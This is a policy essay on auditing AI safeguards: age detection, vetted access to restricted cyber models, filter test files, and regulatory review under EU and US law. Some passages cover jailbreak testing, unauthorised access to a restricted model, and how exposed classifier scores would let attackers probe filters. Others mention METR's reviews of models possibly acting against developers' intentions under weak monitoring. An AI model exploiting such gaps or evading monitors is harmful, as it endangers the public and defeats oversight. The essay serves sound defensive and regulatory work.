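TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in the teen version and considered the appeal process an invasion of privacy, but complaints do not measure how common the error is. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, so even a low false reject rate would affect many adults. If the system identified 88% of 100 million minors and misclassified 5% of 900 million adults, the restricted version would have 88 million minors and 45 million adults.

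The best public test is *ChatGPT for Teens*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days while posing as young teenagers, discussing puberty, middle-school homework and locker combinations. ChatGPT never moved any account to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

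The sample size is the number of accounts, not the number of prompts. If there were five accounts, the result would be compatible with a model that detects up to 45% of such users within a week. A longer test might also have given the model more evidence, since it relies partly on patterns over time. Still, a system that does not respond when a user repeatedly gives their age as 13 is failing to use the plainest evidence available. One such statement might be a joke or a parent's question, but it would be enough to justify asking for proof of age.

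### Whether regulators' doubts apply

Ofcom followed up its doubts about age inference with an investigation into TikTok's methods, and told social media companies that their current inference models would not be good enough to enforce the under-16 ban (*Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children*, 2026). Its evidence was about social media services, so it does not show how accurate ChatGPT's age inference model is.

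Ofcom's objection about delay does apply, because a teenager who gives a false birth date may get the adult version until the model has enough data on their behaviour. OpenAI's safer default could solve this, but it evidently did not cover the institute's test accounts, which stayed in the adult version throughout. Even a short delay matters, because 35% of UK children who use AI chatbots use them daily, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

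Ofcom's other main objection is that inference cannot keep children out of a service they have to join first. This objection is weaker for ChatGPT, which accepts users from the age of 13, so the model only has to tell teenagers from adults after they join. Conversations may also reveal more about age than someone's viewing history does. OpenAI's model could therefore be more accurate than those of the social media companies, but OpenAI should have to prove this with accounts whose owners' ages are known.

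### Who gets the restricted models

OpenAI and Anthropic also use gates for advanced cybersecurity tools, which can help defenders find software flaws or help attackers exploit them.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme started in February 2026 with an automated identity check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that the company later added higher tiers for people who provide further evidence that they are defenders. Individuals must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer checks like those banks use. Since September, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential held on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations supply details of who they are and how they will use the tools.

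Anthropic at first chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, it started Project Glasswing, which gave access to launch partners including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was then adding about 150 organisations, which each had to meet security requirements.

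Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access to the restricted model Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. If Anthropic admits an attacker to Mythos by mistake, it therefore cannot count on Fable's filters to stop them.

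Monitoring has to make up for this. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse, but some customers with existing agreements against data retention can keep those agreements for now. An auditor should ask what share of use this exception covers and how the company detects misuse by these customers.

Monitoring is also harder than on a public chatbot, because verified security testers may write working exploits every day. An alert for every exploit would be useless. The monitor needs a record of which systems each customer has permission to attack, so that it can flag work on any others.

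### Identity as a stand-in for intent

A date of birth is enough to decide an age check. A vetted-access programme uses identity and profession as substitutes for intent, because a passport does not show whether its owner plans to attack a hospital.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, and ten of them are malicious. Two of the ten use forged documents and eight use their own. A perfect identity check stops the two forgers and admits the other eight. The company could truthfully report that nobody had passed under a false identity, although 80% of the malicious applicants got in.

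People can get access without applying. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group had reached Mythos Preview partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was located. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* dated the access to the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have kept the group out, because it did not come in through a partner.

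Hardware passkeys make it much harder to use a stolen password, but an employee can still lend a colleague the device or misuse their own access. OpenAI's terms for organisations partly address this by requiring a customer to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over misuse of the customer's credentials. That gives employers a reason to supervise their staff, though it will not deter an employee who is willing to commit a serious crime.

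Identity checks are still useful because they let a company ban a person instead of an account and give the police someone to look for. OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and combines them with other safeguards.

The same substitution shuts out legitimate people. An independent researcher may have been finding serious flaws for years but have no employer, company website or contract to point to. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained of being refused after passing Persona's identity check. Support replied that the programme offered no retries or appeals and that staff could neither override nor explain a result. One complaint does not show how often this happens, but without appeals, OpenAI is unlikely to find out. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager has a clearer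 remedy than a defender whom this programme wrongly refuses.

These decisions also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A company may have commercial reasons to favour large customers, so someone outside it should check whom it refuses.

### What an auditor should request

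| Figure | How to calculate it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful admissions | People with access who should not have it, as a share of everyone with access | Recheck a random sample of users, and send in test applicants with false credentials |
| Wrongful refusals | Legitimate applicants refused, as a share of legitimate applicants of each type | Send in real researchers whose work an independent panel has verified |
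| Appeal time | Days from refusal to final decision, for the typical case and the slowest tenth | Inspect case records, including appeals that applicants abandoned |
| Misuse after admission | Confirmed cases per 1,000 users in a year | Plant simulated misuse and count how much the company detects |

Wrongful admissions are measured as a share of everyone who has access, because counting only approved applicants would leave out people using borrowed logins and intruders such as the Mythos group.

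Regulators need to break down refusal rates by type of applicant, because a low overall rate can hide a high one among independent researchers or small charities. Even these figures leave out people who never apply because they expect to be refused.

A company may report little misuse because its monitoring misses most of it. Testers can estimate how much it misses by planting cases of their own. If the company detects two of ten planted cases, four detected real cases would suggest a true total of around 20. That estimate is rough because ten is a small sample, and it may be too low because real attackers may hide better than testers do, but it is much more informative than the four cases alone.

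### Displacement to open-weight models

People blocked by a gate can turn to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them or close their accounts, and they can retrain it to remove its refusals.

Pornography regulation has the same problem with sites that do not check ages. Ofcom concluded that age checks were proving effective on individual services that used them properly, but not yet across the sector, because users were moving to unchecked sites. A regulator can fine those sites or seek to have them blocked, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

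However, an attacker may lose more by switching than a teenager does. An unchecked site offers much the same pornography, but an open-weight model may be less capable than the restricted one. The benefit of a gate depends on how much less capable it is. Suppose 100 would-be attackers each have a 4% chance of success with the restricted model, 3% with the best open-weight model and 1% without AI, and a gate stops 90 of them from using the restricted model.

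| What the 90 do next | Expected successes with the gate | Successes prevented, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Give up using AI | 10 × 4% + 90 × 1% = 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Use the open-weight model | 10 × 4% + 90 × 3% = 3.1 | 0.9 |

An assessor who ignored the open-weight model would judge the gate to be three times as useful as it is. Assessors should therefore test the best open-weight models on the same tasks as the restricted model, and repeat the comparison every few months.

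The difference can shrink quickly. Willison noted that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it warned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. In Anthropic's later tests, Opus 5.5 with safeguards off scored 81.3% on rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 is not an open-weight model, and its public version has safeguards, but a rival developer could reach the same level and publish the weights.

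A temporary gate can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time well. For Project Glasswing, regulators should track how many flaws software makers repair before attackers have a comparable model. If they had repaired 7,000 of 10,000 flaws by then, attackers could still look for the other 3,000.

Once an open-weight model matches the restricted one, the gate prevents little misuse but still imposes paperwork and delays on defenders. A regulator could then require the company to justify the gate again. The regulator should be more cautious when a company wants to release a more capable model openly and argues that others will soon do the same. If every developer reasoned that way, attackers would get each new capability sooner, and defenders would have less time to prepare.

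## What AI laws ask for, and a worked assessment file

A regulator's power to make a company justify a gate or a filter depends on the jurisdiction. As of December 2026, the European Union has the strongest powers to demand evidence that an AI safeguard works. US state laws mainly require companies to publish a safety plan and follow it. The British and American testing institutes depend on companies' cooperation.

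### Plans and evidence

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". They must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice with a safety and security chapter that explains how to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

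Under the code, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and reports to the Commission's AI Office when it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company must give its test results and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. The code does not set a maximum miss rate.

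Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these companies. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. The state can seek penalties if a company breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about these risks. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promised only to "test its biology filter regularly" could comply with a filter that missed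 half of all dangerous requests, as long as it reported honestly, while the state could seek penalties from a company that promised to keep misses below 3% and didn't.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now closely follows California's law. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To apply that ban, someone would have had to judge whether the model's safeguards worked.

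| Source of scrutiny | Published plan | Evidence that safeguards work | Power to act on poor results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Summary, where necessary | Required, and sent to the AI Office | Can order changes or withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Required | Summaries of the company's own assessments | Only if the company breaks its plan or misleads |
| New York's RAISE Act | Required from 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California |
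| UK and US testing institutes | Not required | They produce it, by agreement with developers | None of their own |

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to show how its practices fit both the Californian law and the EU code. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework counts a risk as systemic if one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A filter against biological weapons clearly addresses a systemic risk under that definition, but one against ordinary fraud probably does not.

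The testing institutes have produced some of the best evidence about filters, including UK AISI's jailbreaks of OpenAI's models, but they cannot stop a model's launch. When the US government acted against Fable 5 in June, it used export controls, which contain no test of whether a filter works.

### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case goes beyond a published plan of what a company intends to do, because it must include an argument that the result is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

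In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI wants each case reviewed by several senior managers, any of whom could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time.

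In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls from training to release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a summary by the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that the model and its safeguards must pass one review before staff use the model in their work and another before the public uses it. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. Staff use the model with the same biology and cybersecurity classifiers that the public will have, so the company has a chance to find faults before launch.

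The veto matters because it lets a reviewer refuse approval when the argument is weak. But the reviewers work for the company, which also decides how much evidence is enough. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations whose staff would examine its work from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

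### What METR found in a withheld version

An outside review of Anthropic shows why access matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and they read the company's internal report as well as the public version.

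Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides this argument into eight numbered claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", which lets a reviewer dispute one claim at a time. METR's best guess was that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

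That finding is about monitoring the models' own conduct, but it also applies to misuse filters. A regulator that saw only the published file could approve a safeguard it would have rejected after seeing the full file.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. For a longer assessment published in November, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that, according to METR, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that, as a protection for readers, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

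Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on an earlier report from February, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, however, since it can publish that finding but cannot delay a model because of it.

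### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company give embedded evaluators ongoing access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training.

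David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their regulator's rules to suit themselves. The worry has some basis, because testing costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million assessment would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, and 10% for one with $50 million. Large companies could also influence what the tests measure, since they employ many of the people who know how to design such tests.

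But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which a company that only wanted to burden rivals would be unlikely to seek. A law can spare small companies, as SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Whether outside testing leads to capture depends largely on who chooses the testers, who pays them and who sets the pass marks. Sacks's objection is strong if the companies do all three, but much weaker if a regulator does them and publishes its reasons.

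### Decision rules for a sample file

The following file uses illustrative figures to assess an invented filter meant to stop a public chatbot from helping people make biological weapons. The Commission could demand most of this evidence today, and a company's own reviewers could apply the same rules elsewhere. The regulator should set the rules before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to excuse a narrow failure.

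| Entry | Refuse | Accept with conditions | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | It gives no error rates | It covers only some languages or routes to the model, and the company opens only those | It covers every language and route on offer |
| Test set and labelling | The developer trained the filter on the test requests | An outside laboratory still has to check a sample of the labels | Independent specialists labelled the requests without seeing the filter's decisions |
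| Pass marks | The developer chose them after seeing the results | The developer set them beforehand but still has to justify one of them | The developer set and justified both beforehand |
| Overall results | The whole interval for misses is above the limit | An interval includes the limit, or false rejects exceed theirs, and a temporary measure covers the gap | Both intervals are below their limits |
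| Language and profession | Misses in one language are clearly above the limit, or a profession is over its limit and has no other route | One group exceeds its limit, and a temporary measure covers the gap | Every group meets its limit |
| Attack testing | A universal jailbreak still works | A narrow jailbreak still works, and the company can detect its use | Testers found no universal jailbreak in the agreed hours and confirmed every repair |
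| Doubtful cases | The developer deleted them without saying so | The filter passes only if the test excludes them | The filter passes whether or not they count as dangerous |
| Live monitoring | The company cannot list all the routes to the model | Every route has the filter, but one lacks regular checks | The company checks the filter on every route each day |
| Retesting | The approval has no end date | The company has yet to agree a deadline for one kind of retest | Named changes trigger a retest, and the approval expires |

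A refusal on any one measure is enough to reject the filter, because a low rate of false rejects cannot make up for a working universal jailbreak. Each condition of approval needs a deadline, and the approval lapses if the company has not met the condition by then.

### The claim, the test set and the results

The developer's claim follows the template for age checks. When someone openly asks in English, Spanish or Hindi for materially useful help with a biological weapon, the filter lets a useful answer through no more than 3% of the time. It wrongly blocks no more than 0.2% of ordinary requests and no more than 2% of legitimate requests from medical staff, biology teachers or virologists. The top of each rate's 95% confidence interval must be below its limit.

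A 3% limit would be far too loose as the only protection, because an attacker can rephrase a request and try again. The developer justifies the limit by explaining that it applies to open requests and that disguised requests are tested separately. The regulator accepts the claim and both pass marks.

Specialists wrote 340 requests that they considered dangerous, and three other specialists labelled each one independently. All three agreed that 300 were dangerous, and the testers set the other 40 aside as doubtful. An outside laboratory keeps the requests, so the developer cannot train on them. Translators put the 300 into Spanish and Hindi. The testers ran the filter with a version of the model that does not refuse, because the model's own refusals would otherwise hide some of the filter's misses. They also re-examined every harmless request that the filter blocked.

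| Requests | Errors | Rate | 95% interval | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, English | 3 of 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% to 2.9% | 3% |
| Dangerous, Spanish | 2 of 300 | 0.7% | 0.1% to 2.4% | 3% |
| Dangerous, Hindi | 12 of 300 | 4.0% | 2.1% to 6.9% | 3% |
| Ordinary traffic | 22 of 20,000 | 0.11% | 0.07% to 0.17% | 0.2% |
| Medical staff | 6 of 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.3% | 2% |
| Biology teachers | 9 of 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% to 1.7% | 2% |
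| Virologists | 64 of 1,000 | 6.4% | 5.0% to 8.1% | 2% |

English, which the file uses for the overall result, passes narrowly. A fourth miss would have raised the top of the interval to 3.4%. A filter that really misses 1% of requests would fail a test of this size about 35% of the time, so the developer would have done better to test 1,000 requests. The filter could then have missed up to 19 and still passed.

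The interval for Hindi includes 3%, so the test has not shown whether the filter is over or under the limit. The regulator accepts the filter on condition that the company sends all biology questions in Hindi to a much less capable model until the filter passes a retest. This makes the service worse for Hindi speakers, so the company has 60 days to fix the filter.

The result for virologists is clearly over their limit. The regulator would refuse the filter if virologists had no other way to get answers, but the company has an access gate for verified researchers. Approval is conditional on the gate deciding 90% of applications within ten working days and offering an appeal. If only 50 virologists wrote the 1,000 requests, the true uncertainty would be larger than the interval shows.

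### Doubtful cases and attacks

The filter let through useful answers to 10 of the 40 doubtful requests, which specialists cannot agree about. If all 40 count as dangerous, the English result becomes 13 misses in 340, or 3.8%, and the filter fails, so the decision depends on these requests.

Asking a fourth specialist might settle a few of them, but many will be questions that a vaccine researcher and an attacker could both ask. The regulator therefore requires the company to write a rule for such questions. The company chooses to block them for everyone except verified researchers. It then has to repeat the test for virologists, because the new rule will increase false rejects among virologists who have not applied for access.

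For the attack test, 12 skilled people spent 1,500 hours in total trying to defeat the filter. They knew how it worked but could not see its scores. They found no universal jailbreak, which suggests a rate below about one per 500 hours if every hour had the same chance of success. One method worked on 4 of 20 questions. The developer fixed the filter in six days, and the same testers confirmed that the method and simple variations of it no longer worked. The regulator accepts this entry.

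The rule against universal jailbreaks is strict. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in every round of testing before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, so a similar rule for cybersecurity filters could have delayed the launch. Such a strict rule is easier to justify for biological weapons, where a single useful answer may do irreversible harm.

### Monitoring and retesting

A filter can pass every test and still not be running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked nothing in traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had this access and exchanged roughly 133 million messages and replies with the models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody received a warning. Anthropic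 later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

Counting flags would not reliably reveal this kind of fault, since a quiet week and a broken filter can both produce few flags. The imaginary company sends 20 known dangerous requests a day through every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors. If the filter misses 3% of such requests, four or more misses on one route in a day would happen by chance only about once a year, so four misses trigger an investigation. A switched-off filter would miss all 20 on the first day. The company must change the requests regularly and keep their results separate from the filter's own records. The regulator accepts the monitoring plan.

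The company also has to retest after any change to the model, the classifier, its threshold or the policy on what to block. If it adds a language or changes the weaker model that handles diverted requests, it must retest that part. When a new jailbreak is published, it must run an attack test within three days. The approval expires after six months even if nothing has changed. According to Blockport, OpenAI has committed to reassess its model reports under the EU rules at the same interval. The regulator accepts this entry too, so the filter can launch once the measures for Hindi speakers, virologists and doubtful requests are in place.

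### What to publish

The regulator and the outside testers need the whole file, but publishing all of it would help attackers. Suppose, for example, that a filter blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a dangerous request scores 0.9. If an attacker changes a few words and the score falls to 0.8, they still see only that the filter blocked the request. If they could see the scores, they would know that the change had helped, keep it and try another. If they also knew the threshold, they would know how much further the score had to fall. A pornography site can publish its challenge age at less risk, because few children can test thousands of small changes to a face.

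| Part of the file | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and pass marks | All of it | Nothing |
| Test set | Number of requests, who labelled them and how often they disagreed | The requests themselves |
| Results | Error counts and intervals | Scores and the exact threshold |
| Attack testing | Hours, testers' access, number of successes and repair times | Methods that still work |
| Monitoring | Routes covered, and failures once repaired | The planted requests and current gaps |

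It is harder to decide whether to publish results by language. Publishing the 4% miss rate for Hindi would show attackers which language to use, but withholding it would leave Hindi speakers unable to see why they get a worse service. The company can publish the figure once it sends Hindi biology questions to the weaker model, because attackers would then gain much less from using Hindi.

Confidentiality can also protect a company from embarrassment. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, which is a reasonable motive. It also redacted caveats about six of its ten security controls without naming those controls, so readers cannot tell which ones to trust less. SB 53 lets companies redact documents for reasons such as security and trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of material they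 removed and justify removing it.

A regulator could also require the outside reviewer, rather than the company, to state whether the withheld evidence makes the safeguard look stronger or weaker than the published evidence does. With one such sentence in its October review, METR told readers that the monitoring was weaker than it appeared, without telling attackers how to get past it.
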